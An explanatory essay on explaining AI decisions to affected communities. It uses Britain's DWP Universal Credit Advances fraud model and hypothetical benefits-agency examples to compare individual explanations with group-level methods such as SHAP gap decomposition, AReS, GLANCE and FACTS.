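# Explaining AI decisions to affected communities

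## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to a community?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The field exists because many machine-learning models are opaque. They learn their rules from data, and even experts often cannot explain in plain words why a model gave a particular output. Most XAI methods produce an individual explanation, an account of why a system produced one output about one person. But a single system may decide about millions of people, and no one person's case shows some of what they would like to know, such as whether the system flags older people more often than younger ones. A group-level explanation is an account of why a system treats a group as it does, across many decisions.

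In Britain, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills until the first payment. Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. According to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, the model learned from past fraudulent claims, gives claimants a risk score and flags those above a threshold. A DWP employee then reviews the evidence and approves or declines the payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

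A user is a person who operates an AI system or reads its output, such as a caseworker or someone typing to a chatbot. A decision subject is a person the system decides about, who may never see or use it. The claimant who asks for an advance is a decision subject. The employee is a slightly unusual user, because DWP passes on the referral but hides the score. DWP also mixes in requests the model rated low-risk and does not reveal which referrals came from the model, so that a high rating cannot sway the decision.

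The gap between these two people matters for anyone designing an explanation. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divided the people around a machine-learning system into six roles:

- creators, who build or own it
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs
- executors, who make the decision
- decision subjects
- data subjects, whose personal data trained it
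- examiners, who audit or investigate it

"User" here covers both operators and executors. A driver using a route planner on a phone is operator, executor and decision subject at once, so an explanation on the screen reaches the person the decision affects. When a judge consults a prediction of whether a defendant will be dangerous on bail, the explanation reaches the judge, and the defendant learns only what the judge passes on. Users and decision subjects may also want different things. For instance, a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the scoring will game it.

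An affected community consists of people exposed to the same AI system's decisions, whether or not they know each other or are organised. Some communities are already organised, such as a union of delivery riders, which has members, officers and an address where a company could send an explanation. Members of a demographic community, such as an ethnic group or people in their late fifties, usually know that they belong, but nobody can receive an explanation on behalf of all of them.

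Other groups exist only because a model sorts people together. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups* gives dog owners, "sad teens" and video gamers as examples, along with groups that a system defines by scrolling behaviour or choice of web browser. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, calls these algorithmic groups. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she argues that membership is in practice as hard to change as an inborn trait. She attributes this to opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept. The last of these seems to make explanation most difficult, because people can hardly ask how a system treats their group if they have no word for the group and do not know they are in it.

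### The standard methods

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. In an example from *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024), an image classifier labels a picture "dog," and feature attribution highlights the pixels around the ears and tail as the most influential. When the output concerns a person, the inputs are facts about that person.

SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, uses a rule from game theory to measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant. Learning only that an applicant has large debts raises the prediction to 30%, learning only that the applicant's job is new raises it to 20%, and learning both raises it to 60%. If the debts come first, they add 20 points and the job then adds 30. If the job comes first, it adds 10 and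 the debts then add 40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the debts get 30 points and the job gets 20. With more inputs, it averages over every possible order, and the shares always add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one.

Those numbers describe how the model's output changes, not what causes default in the world. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research in which non-experts consistently took feature importance to be causal. To address this, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes making providers attach instructions on what a reader can and cannot conclude.

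A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Smart and Kasirzadeh's example is a loan that the model would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. Software typically finds such a statement by searching altered versions of the application for one that stays close to the original but gets a different decision. Sometimes the result points to recourse, meaning steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. But a valid counterfactual can also depend on something the person can't change, such as being twenty years younger.

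Both methods usually give local explanations, which concern particular outputs. Global explanations describe how the model behaves on average across all its inputs. For a model that predicts house prices, a global method might set the size of every house in the data to 80 square metres, average the predictions, repeat this at 90 and 100, and plot the curve. This partial dependence plot shows how the average predicted price across all the houses changes with size.

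Explaining decisions about a group falls somewhere between local and global explanation. Smart and Kasirzadeh allow a local explanation to cover a specific group of predictions, but the usual examples cover only one. A global average can completely hide the effect on a group. If working more hours raises the risk score for half of all claimants and lowers it equally for the other half, the average curve is flat, and a reader would conclude that hours make no difference.

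In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the weights and activations of a neural network (the numbers it learned in training and the signals that pass through it) and try to reconstruct the procedure it follows. This is hard because the parts of a network do not line up neatly with human concepts. In one language model, for example, researchers found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue for adding socio-structural explanations, which draw on social institutions and conditions outside the model.

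### How the research came to centre on individuals

Smart and Kasirzadeh note that researchers typically try to explain a model's prediction. When a system judges people, each prediction is about one person. The explanations were also intended for individual readers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions of explainable AI (XAI), including one from 2018 that describes it as an effort to improve transparency and "users' understanding of AI".

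Early researchers did consider the people affected by AI decisions. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM, lists four audiences for explanations: decision makers such as loan officers and social workers, "affected users" such as patients and loan applicants, regulators, and the people who build the systems. It says affected users want to know whether the system treated them fairly and which factors they could change to get a different result. Wanting to know what to change is an individual concern, but fairness is harder to explain to one person at a time because it often depends on how other people fared. Yet the scheme assigns concern for effects on society to regulators. The six roles that Tomsett and colleagues proposed likewise don't include decision subjects acting together. A community could perhaps count as an examiner, though their examples of examiners are regulators,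 tribunal jurors and a defendant's lawyers.

*Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) recounts that research on recourse also began with individuals facing adverse decisions. Yet *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that patients, applicants and defendants often receive vague rationales, while developers typically have rich access to a model's internals. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) likewise observe that explanations rarely address what the people personally affected by decisions need to know.

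In *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), an essay for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Judith Faßbender objected to the focus on individuals. She pointed out that none of the field's standard audiences (the developer, the domain expert and the affected party) has an intrinsic concern with collective interests. The often-cited example of a refused loan draws attention to decisions that heavily affect one person. A search suggestion or recommended post barely affects any one person but may matter a great deal across millions, and she cites Facebook's recommendations and the growth of extremist groups. She proposes a fourth audience, the "public advocate", which is a campaign group or professional body that receives general information about the model as well as explanations of individual cases, and uses both on behalf of others.

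The proposal is attractive because an advocate has expertise and bargaining power that a lone claimant lacks. It fits organised communities best, since somebody would first have to discover that an algorithmic group exists. In any community, the advocate would still have to pass the explanation on to the members.

### About a group, to a group, with a group

"An explanation for a group" can mean an account of how the group is treated, an account addressed to the group, or an account the group helps produce. An explanation can easily be one of these without being the others, but people often conflate them.

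DWP's internal fairness analysis of its Advances model described groups of people but was not addressed to them or, as far as the public record shows, made with them. The department wrote the 11-page analysis before it published anything detailed, and found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Detailed information on the department's fairness analysis first came out in July 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

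The July 2025 assessment compares groups by relative likelihood, which is the proportion of one group that experiences an outcome divided by the proportion of a comparison group that does. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred. Once referred, they were about equally likely to be refused (0.97, not a statistically significant difference), so they also had at least roughly 2.27 times as many referrals per request that staff went on to clear. Claimants aged 55 to 65 fared worse on both measures, as they were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal.

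These figures show that a difference exists and how large it is, but not why it exists, so they fall short of a full group-level explanation. DWP offers one general reason, which is that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so their requests may resemble honest requests from a particular group. Nobody outside the department can check how far this accounts for the 2.27. The government's public register entry for the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model's inputs only as "features using claim characteristics" and withholds its architecture and training data.

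An account can also be addressed to a group without describing how that group is treated. DWP's privacy policy tells all claimants that the department may use their data to detect fraud, including with artificial intelligence, but not whether people of their age face more checks. Advice organisations also write for claimants about procedure. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* offers a guide and a video, for advisers to share with clients, on how DWP checks existing Universal Credit claims. Those checks may soon involve a model. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing one to identify claims for review, with staff still making all decisions.

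The method in Hind and colleagues suggests how a group could help produce explanations that each still concern one decision and go to one person. Their training data pairs each example with the right decision and a reason for it, such as "insufficient salary", and the model learns to predict both. In their version, a domain expert writes the reasons. If a claimants' organisation wrote them instead, each refused claimant would receive a reason in words that the community had chosen.

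More ambitious schemes combine two of the meanings. *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* proposes that groups file structured reports of faults in AI-generated images of urban places. Enough reports would oblige the institution to act, and citizen panels would review the changes. Under this scheme, the community helps explain how the system fails people like them, and the institution receives that explanation first.

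### What people can do with an explanation

To contest an automated decision is to challenge it, or the system behind it, before a person who has the power to change it. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal in the ordinary way, but DWP provides no separate process for challenging the model. Whether groups have a legal right to more is a separate question.

An audit is a systematic test of an AI system. In a participatory audit, affected people help choose the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, usually done before deployment. Oversight is the power to inspect a system's behaviour and have it corrected, restricted or stopped.

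Explanation and oversight are easy to confuse because the same documents often serve both. DWP exercised oversight of its own model in July 2025, when it judged that the model needed retraining because of the disparities but could keep running. Outside bodies have had less information. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns that the model might discriminate by nationality and sought assurance from DWP. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records the outcome as "no further action".

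In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (the legal term for traits such as age, race and disability). The department's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement presumably doesn't cover the Advances model, which sends requests to staff who decide on a payment.

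## What can individual explanations not show?

A claimant could receive a full and truthful explanation of why DWP's model referred their request and still learn none of the rates that Ben Spencer asked for, because those rates concern many cases at once. This is one argument that individual explanations are not enough. Another is that some advice stops working when many people take it.

### True letters and a hidden pattern

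In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency scores 10,000 claimants for fraud risk, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B. It flags 400 people in each group, which is 20% of group A and 5% of group B, so members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged. The agency gives all 800 people the same reason, "irregular income", and the reason is true in every case, because each person would have avoided the flag with a steady income.

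The argument runs as follows:

1. Each letter states a true fact about one claimant's data and how it affected the decision.
2. The fourfold difference is a fact about rates. To calculate it, someone needs to know how many people the agency flagged in each group and how many it scored.
3. No letter contains those numbers, and nobody can work them out from what the letters do contain.
4. So every letter can be true, and every recipient can understand it perfectly, without anyone learning of the difference.

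The third premise most needs testing, because claimants might pool their letters. Someone who collected all 800 would find 400 from each group and might well conclude that the agency treats the groups evenly. The same letters could have come from an agency that scored 5,000 people in each group and flagged 8% of both. The missing information is about the people the agency scored but did not flag, who got no letter.

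Pooling works better when the letters differ. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two job candidates with identical qualifications, one with a stereotypically white male name and one with a Black female name. A hiring system that uses a language model rejects both. The man's letter identifies a gap in leadership experience that he could address, while the woman's states only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. Neither candidate could detect the unequal treatment without seeing the other's letter.

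Asking whether group membership changed the decision wouldn't reveal the agency's pattern either. Suppose the agency flags everyone with an irregular income and nobody else, and irregular incomes are four times as common in group A as in group B, perhaps because more of group A's members do seasonal work. If a flagged claimant in group A asks whether the agency would still have flagged them had they belonged to group B, with everything else the same, the answer is yes. Every flagged member of group A would get that answer, even though the agency checks group A at four times the rate of group B.

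Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also separate claims about individuals from claims about groups. A model can unjustly harm a group without harming every member, and one person's race-based rejection does not establish discrimination against the whole group. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) similarly notes that software that tests for bias by comparing pairs of similar people can miss patterns that affect entire subgroups.

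A fourfold difference is not necessarily unfair. The agency could defend its rule more easily if reviewers confirmed fraud equally often among the flagged members of both groups than if they cleared nearly everyone in group A. But that comparison also requires rates for each group. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that judging fairness requires information about how a decision-maker applies its criteria across populations. Sometimes it also requires a reason why a criterion counts. In her example, a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Such a history might indicate responsible borrowing or merely correlate with wealth, and the applicant can't tell which from the refusal. An explanation that cites "irregular income" likewise doesn't show why that criterion counts.

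### Advice that fails when many people follow it

Suppose a college gives its 100 places to the applicants with the highest scores. It correctly tells each of 300 rejected applicants that ten more points would have got them in. If all 300 then gain ten points, 400 people, including the original 100, will meet the old cutoff for the same 100 places.

The advice given to each applicant is correct only if everyone else's score stays the same. When many applicants follow such advice, the other scores change too, and because the number of places is fixed, at least 300 of the 400 applicants must miss out. Even if only one applicant succeeds, that person takes a place from somebody else.

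How badly the advice fails depends on who is still competing. Suppose the old cutoff was 70, and the 300 rejected applicants all scored 60 and then followed the advice to reach 70. If the original 100 all scored above 70 and apply again, they take all the places again and none of the 300 gets in. If the original 100 have left and the college opens 100 new places, one in three of the 300 gets in, provided nobody new applies.

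Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a competition in which successful applicants leave and new ones arrive. They measured how often applicants who took the recommended steps then got the result they wanted. Across nine versions of the simulation, each lasting 50 rounds, the advice was rarely reliable. They point out that delay makes this worse, because raising a credit score by 50 points might take six months to a year, and by then the lender's criteria may have changed.

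Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, kept the successful applicants in the competition and ran tests on four real datasets and two synthetic ones. Advice to reach the old threshold took effort to follow but barely raised people's acceptance rate compared with doing nothing. Aiming for higher scores worked better but took more effort. The results also depended on how many people acted. On German credit data, 31% of rejected applicants won acceptance when everyone followed Jabbari's adjusted advice. When half of them followed it, total effort halved but the share accepted fell only to 21%, because those who acted faced less competition.

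Jabbari's method also chooses who receives advice, and it can choose people from one group more often than another. On a dataset of adults' incomes, it recommended action to about 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points among rejected men and 11 among rejected women. A woman who received no recommendation would have had no way to know that men were more likely to receive one.

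Coordinating advice better solves part of the problem. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) compares individual advice to a navigation app that creates congestion by sending each driver along their own best route. It proposes calculating everyone's advice together. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes advice that should still lead to acceptance within a set number of future rounds, even though the threshold changes each round.

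But advice cannot create more places. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) models many applicants and many lenders, each of which can serve only so many people. When the lenders together have room for everyone, a central planner can in principle shift capacity between them so that each applicant gets the option that takes the least effort. When they lack room, some applicants go unserved.

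The limited-places argument applies to fewer systems than the hidden-pattern argument. It doesn't apply to a benefit that pays everyone who qualifies, because there is no fixed number of places, but the number of checks on claimants may be limited. If an agency can review 800 cases and flags the 800 highest scores, a claimant who drops off the list by lowering their score pushes somebody else onto it.

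Recourse can also backfire even when places are not limited. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes a decision-maker that, once it can offer recourse, demands extra steps from people just above the old cutoff, whom it would otherwise have accepted outright. These findings all come from simulations or mathematical models, so they show that advice to many people can fail, but not how often real applicants have followed it and lost out.

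### Accepting the rule or questioning it

Advice on recourse takes the decision rule for granted. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses the example of a loan to explain the difference between recourse and contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to expect a default. They change their circumstances so that they would now repay, and the lender's decision changes too. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid anyway and that only the decision needs to change.

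Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision, while contestation challenges a past one. Recourse assumes that the applicant and the lender cooperate, but contestation is adversarial because the lender may not want anyone to find its mistake.

Recourse therefore needs facts that a person can change, such as savings or work experience, while contestation often depends on facts that they can't change, such as race or age. A job applicant can't act on "You would have got an interview if you were white", but it is strong evidence of discrimination. The claimant with an irregular income might seek recourse by finding steadier work, or contest the decision by asking whether an irregular income is a sign of fraud at all.

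Huang and Grote use "contestability" narrowly, for challenges to a single decision. They call the question of whether a model is fit for use on a whole population "justification", and they expect developers and institutions to answer it with the help of experts. Leaving this question to them makes sense for testing accuracy, which most claimants can't do. But it means that members of group A might have no grounds to contest their individual decisions even if the agency should not be using the model.

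### What evidence a person needs

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations give people enough evidence to contest a decision. Their fairly low standard requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but not proof that the decision was wrong.

One example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs that required personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. A useful counterfactual would be that a better score would have got him an interview. Without it, he could hardly argue that he was rejected because of the test. But he would also need to show that his illness explained the score and had little bearing on the work.

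The larger difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true at once, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. Perhaps Behm would also have got an interview with more work experience. An employer that wanted to avoid a dispute could tell him only that. Sending every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Someone checking for discrimination therefore has to test race, sex and the two together. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

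Other mistakes call for different evidence. For example, a bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but she might receive one about something else. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the records and ask whether they are right.

In another invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't fit him.

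Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with a case worker to help choose them. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. A case worker who handled many complaints might also notice that most of them came from one group. That would only be a suspicion without figures on the people the agency didn't flag, but it could prompt someone to ask for those figures.

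Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations as evidence. A counterfactual may show a refused applicant that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. If the two deserve the same treatment, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the other applicant, in which case the lender should refuse both.

Similar limits have been proved for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum of the inputs. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. Even when an explanation from either method conflicts with a sound intuition about how the model should behave, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases.

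The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing it. An error nearby might be a good enough reason to look again. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- Equally good models disagree about the person. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, so they could easily have ended up with a different model of similar quality. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is right. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that applicant.
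- The decision-maker used incorrect data, and the correct data would produce a different decision.
- The person has relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might have earlier drafts and a version history.

All of this evidence concerns one person. Even if a claimant in group A had an accurate record, the models agreed on the case and the claimant had nothing to add, the fourfold difference would remain. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside because fairness researchers already study it. Their account could greatly help someone harmed by a mistake but offers little to a group burdened by a consistently applied rule.

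### Do individual explanations still have a place?

Someone who can't pay this week's bills needs the agency to correct this week's decision, and learning about the 20% and the 5% won't do that. A group statistic wouldn't have revealed the error in Aisha's record either. Taylor accepts that an explanation can help someone pursue their own goals even if it contains too little to judge the system's effects on society. This is a good reason to keep individual explanations, but it doesn't answer the hidden-pattern argument, which claims only that they are incomplete.

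A more direct reply is that the agency could add a sentence to the letter giving the rate of flags in each group. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a right that already goes beyond the individual case. She bases it on people's interest in being able to represent themselves to powerful institutions and plan around their rules. In her view, institutions owe people a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, along with facts about what generally causes outcomes such as loan repayment. She adds that experts should be available to help free of charge.

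Her example of Australia's automated welfare debts shows why general rules matter. The government's algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year and compared the result with the benefits they had received. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight. The system therefore sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or insecure jobs. One notice could look like an isolated mistake, but anyone who knew how the algorithm averaged income could see that it would make the same mistake for others with uneven earnings.

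Adding group facts to letters would work, but only because the letters would then include a group-level explanation. Someone would also have to choose which groups to compare. A letter comparing groups A and B might miss a larger gap between two other groups, and nobody would think to include an algorithmic group that has no name.

Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to explanation. Taylor argues that complex models may not yield the explanations people need, and that software has no reasons of its own. She adds that taking the right seriously would mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and police forces far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers. She doesn't treat this as decisive, but thinks it makes the right harder to defend. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy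 or not the best way to get what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider those cases too rare to support a general right.

Vredenburgh replies that high-level rules are fairly cheap to provide, and notes that employers are already expected under British guidance to have clear disciplinary rules and to record their reasons for acting. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an institution perhaps shouldn't automate its decisions if it can't afford to support the people who contest them. That seems right for decisions with serious consequences, though it would be a heavy demand for minor ones.

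Taylor instead proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes, whatever their reasons. Huang and Grote object that this takes away the individual's ability to act, and Taylor does not settle how well her proposal would protect that ability. But checking outcomes by group is how someone would discover that the agency flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B. Her proposal therefore supports the hidden-pattern argument, which none of these replies refutes. The limited-places argument also holds, but only where places are scarce and many people act on the advice. Even with the agency's rates, though, nobody could tell why its model treats an irregular income as a sign of fraud.

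## How can a model's treatment of a group be explained technically?

The agency flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. Someone with access to the agency's model and data can work out which inputs produce this gap. One method divides the 15 points among the model's inputs. Most other methods start from counterfactuals and compare what each group would have to change to get a different result.

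### Dividing a gap among the inputs

Suppose the model uses three facts about each claimant: whether their income is irregular, their postcode and whether documents are missing. SHAP calculates how much each fact contributes to each claimant's result. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the average result is 0.08, because the agency flags 8% of claimants. A flagged claimant's contributions therefore add up to 0.92, and everyone else's add up to −0.08.

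To explain the gap, an analyst averages each input's contributions within each group and subtracts:

*share of the gap = average contribution in group A − average contribution in group B*

Both groups start from the same 8%, so it cancels out and the three shares must add up to the whole gap. In percentage points, the result might be:

| Input | Average in group A | Average in group B | Share of the gap |
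|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | +7.2 | −1.8 | 9 |
| Missing documents | +1.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Postcode | +3.2 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Total | +12 | −3 | 15 |

Postcode accounts for 4 of the 15 points in the gap. A claimants' organisation could not have learned this from the 800 letters, which mentioned only irregular income, and it could now ask the agency to justify using postcode. Removing postcode wouldn't necessarily shrink the gap by 4 points, because a retrained model might rely more on the other inputs.

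The split describes how the model flags people, but does not by itself prove discrimination. The calculation doesn't use the reviewers' findings, so the table would be the same even if the reviewers cleared nearly everyone in group A.

A low number does not rule out discrimination by the agency either. If the model never receives claimants' ethnicity, the usual calculation attributes none of the gap to ethnicity, even if postcode is a close proxy for it.

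The numbers also depend on a technical choice that most readers would never hear about. To measure what one input adds, the software must fill in values for the inputs it leaves out. It can draw those values from all claimants, or only from claimants who match on the inputs it keeps. Suppose everyone in one district has an irregular income, nobody elsewhere does, and the model uses only postcode. Postcode gets the entire contribution if the software draws from all claimants, but income gets half if it draws only from matching ones, because a claimant's district can be inferred from their income. The contributions add up correctly either way, so an agency that didn't want to discuss postcodes could choose the second method without publishing anything false.

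All of this requires knowing who belongs to each group, and agencies often lack complete records of protected traits. If the agency had recorded group membership for only half of group A and flagged 20% of that half, the rate for all of group A could be anywhere from 10%, if it flagged none of the others, to 60%, if it flagged all of them.

A single share can also hide where the gap arises. A method called FALE (fairness-aware accumulated local effects) plots how a measure of unfairness changes across the values of one input. For example, an analyst could use it to see whether the gap between groups A and B is widest among claimants in their fifties.

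### Summarising advice for whole groups

The organisation may also want to know what its members could do about a flag, and whether the answer differs between groups. One counterfactual per person would produce hundreds of separate statements. AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) presented in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, condenses them into a short set of nested rules. The outer "if" describes a group, and the inner "if" and "then" describe a starting position and a change. For the benefits agency, part of a summary might look like this:

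- If the claimant belongs to group A:
  - if income is irregular and documents are missing, then supply the documents and show six months of steady income.
- If the claimant belongs to group B:
  - if income is irregular and documents are missing, then supply the documents.

Anyone reading the two rules together can see that group A has to do more.

The software first lists combinations of facts that occur reasonably often (in at least 1% of the data, in the published experiments). It then looks for the set of rules with the highest total score:

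*λ₁ × correctness + λ₂ × coverage + λ₃ × ease + λ₄ × smallness of change*

Correctness falls with every person for whom the advice would not change the decision. Coverage is the number of people to whom some rule applies. Ease is higher when the rules involve facts that people can easily change, and smallness of change is higher for advice to earn $5,000 more than for advice to earn $50,000 more. The λs are weights that the analyst sets. Rawal and Lakkaraju kept the set simple by allowing at most 20 rules, 10 groups and 7 conditions in any rule. Finding the best set takes too long on large problems, so the software uses an approximate search.

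To score ease, someone has to say how hard each fact is to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking experts to compare two facts at a time and fitting a standard statistical model to the answers:

*probability that i is harder to change than j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)*

Here βᵢ is the cost of changing fact i. If nine out of ten comparisons rate income as harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's cost is about 2.2 higher, since e^2.2 is roughly 9. A claimants' organisation could easily supply these comparisons, and its answers might be quite different from an expert's. In the experiments, though, the researchers drew the probabilities at random instead of collecting comparisons, so the low costs they report show that the search works but don't measure how much effort real people would need.

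The tests of AReS used data on 1,000 German loan applicants, 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida (the COMPAS dataset), and 18,876 defendants in bail cases. They compared AReS with methods that produce advice for individuals. For a neural network trained on the loan data, AReS's advice would have reversed 78% of refusals, against 50% for the best comparison method. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the figures were 40% and 31%. For the neural network on COMPAS, AReS and the best comparison method both reached about 99%.

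Rawal and Lakkaraju also ran an online study with 21 people. They built a model that required members of one racial group to change twice as many facts, and showed each participant either the AReS rules or an average of individual advice. Of those who saw the rules, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly. Only two of the ten who saw the averages noticed it, and neither could describe it. In a follow-up with 36 more people, AReS helped considerably with a neural network (89% noticed the bias, against 44%), but with a simpler model 89% noticed it either way. The 36 people were split across four conditions, so one participant could change a result by about 11 percentage points. The researchers were thinking of decision-makers who vet a model before launch, and they don't describe any participant as someone such a model had judged.

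Later results for AReS were much worse. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) retested a faster version, Fast AReS, and three other methods on five datasets with three types of model, allowing each method only four pieces of advice to cover everyone. On Adult, a census dataset from which models predict whether someone earns over $50,000, Fast AReS found advice that worked for between 6% and 12% of people with an unfavourable prediction. Its best result in all 15 tests was 75%, and the paper regards anything below 80% as impractical. The limit of four probably explains some of this, since the original experiments needed about 10 to 15 rules to reach full accuracy.

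Their own method, GLANCE, sorts the affected people into many small clusters and finds several changes that would work at the centre of each. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose people and changes are most alike until four remain, and keeps the most effective change for each. Its advice worked for at least 95% of people in every test and typically took under five minutes to compute. Fast AReS usually took between two and a half and seven minutes, and CET gave no answer on the Adult dataset after 20 hours.

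High coverage can require large changes from the people who follow the advice. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, GLANCE covered 99% of people for one type of model, with changes averaging 20 units, where one unit is roughly a tenth of an input's range or a switch from one category to another. Group-CF, a rival method, covered 78% with changes averaging under 6 units.

The 55 people who compared the results were mainly PhD students and machine-learning researchers. They preferred GLANCE's three actions to another method's lists of 58 to 526, even though the long lists helped more people and required less effort. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to understand the model. A claimant who has to carry out the advice might well prefer the long list if it contains an easier action. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested counterfactuals for groups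 of similar cases on 207 people and measured their accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and trust. Those measures cover how well people read an explanation, but a group that wants to challenge a system needs more than that.

### Comparing how easily two groups can change a decision

Suppose supplying missing documents clears 25% of the flagged people in group A and 75% of those in group B. Two other steps are equally easy, and each flagged person needs exactly one of the three. A steady income would also clear everyone, but we exclude it here because it takes too long to achieve.

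| Step | Clears in group A | Clears in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Supply missing documents | 25% | 75% |
| Get a letter from an employer | 50% | 25% |
| Correct an old address | 25% | 0% |
| Everyone takes the step that works for them | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone takes the same step, the best one for their group | 50% | 75% |

FACTS, a method from Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, makes both comparisons in the last two rows. It defines the effectiveness of an action *a* for a group *G* of people with unfavourable decisions as:

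*eff(a, G) = number of people in G whose decision a would change ÷ number of people in G*

In the micro view, each person picks their own best action, so the group's effectiveness is the share of people for whom at least one action works. A person's cost is the lowest cost among the actions that work for them. In the macro view, everyone takes the same action, so the group's effectiveness is the largest share of people for whom any single action works. Group A's claimants look as well placed as the others in the micro view but worse off in the macro view.

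The macro view matters most when an outside body pays for the help. If the agency funded a scheme to help all flagged claimants find missing documents, it would clear 100 of the 400 in group A and 300 of the 400 in group B. That would leave 15% of all group A's claimants flagged and 1.25% of group B's. Even though the scheme was open to both groups, it would make group A's claimants twelve times as likely as group B's to be flagged, up from four times.

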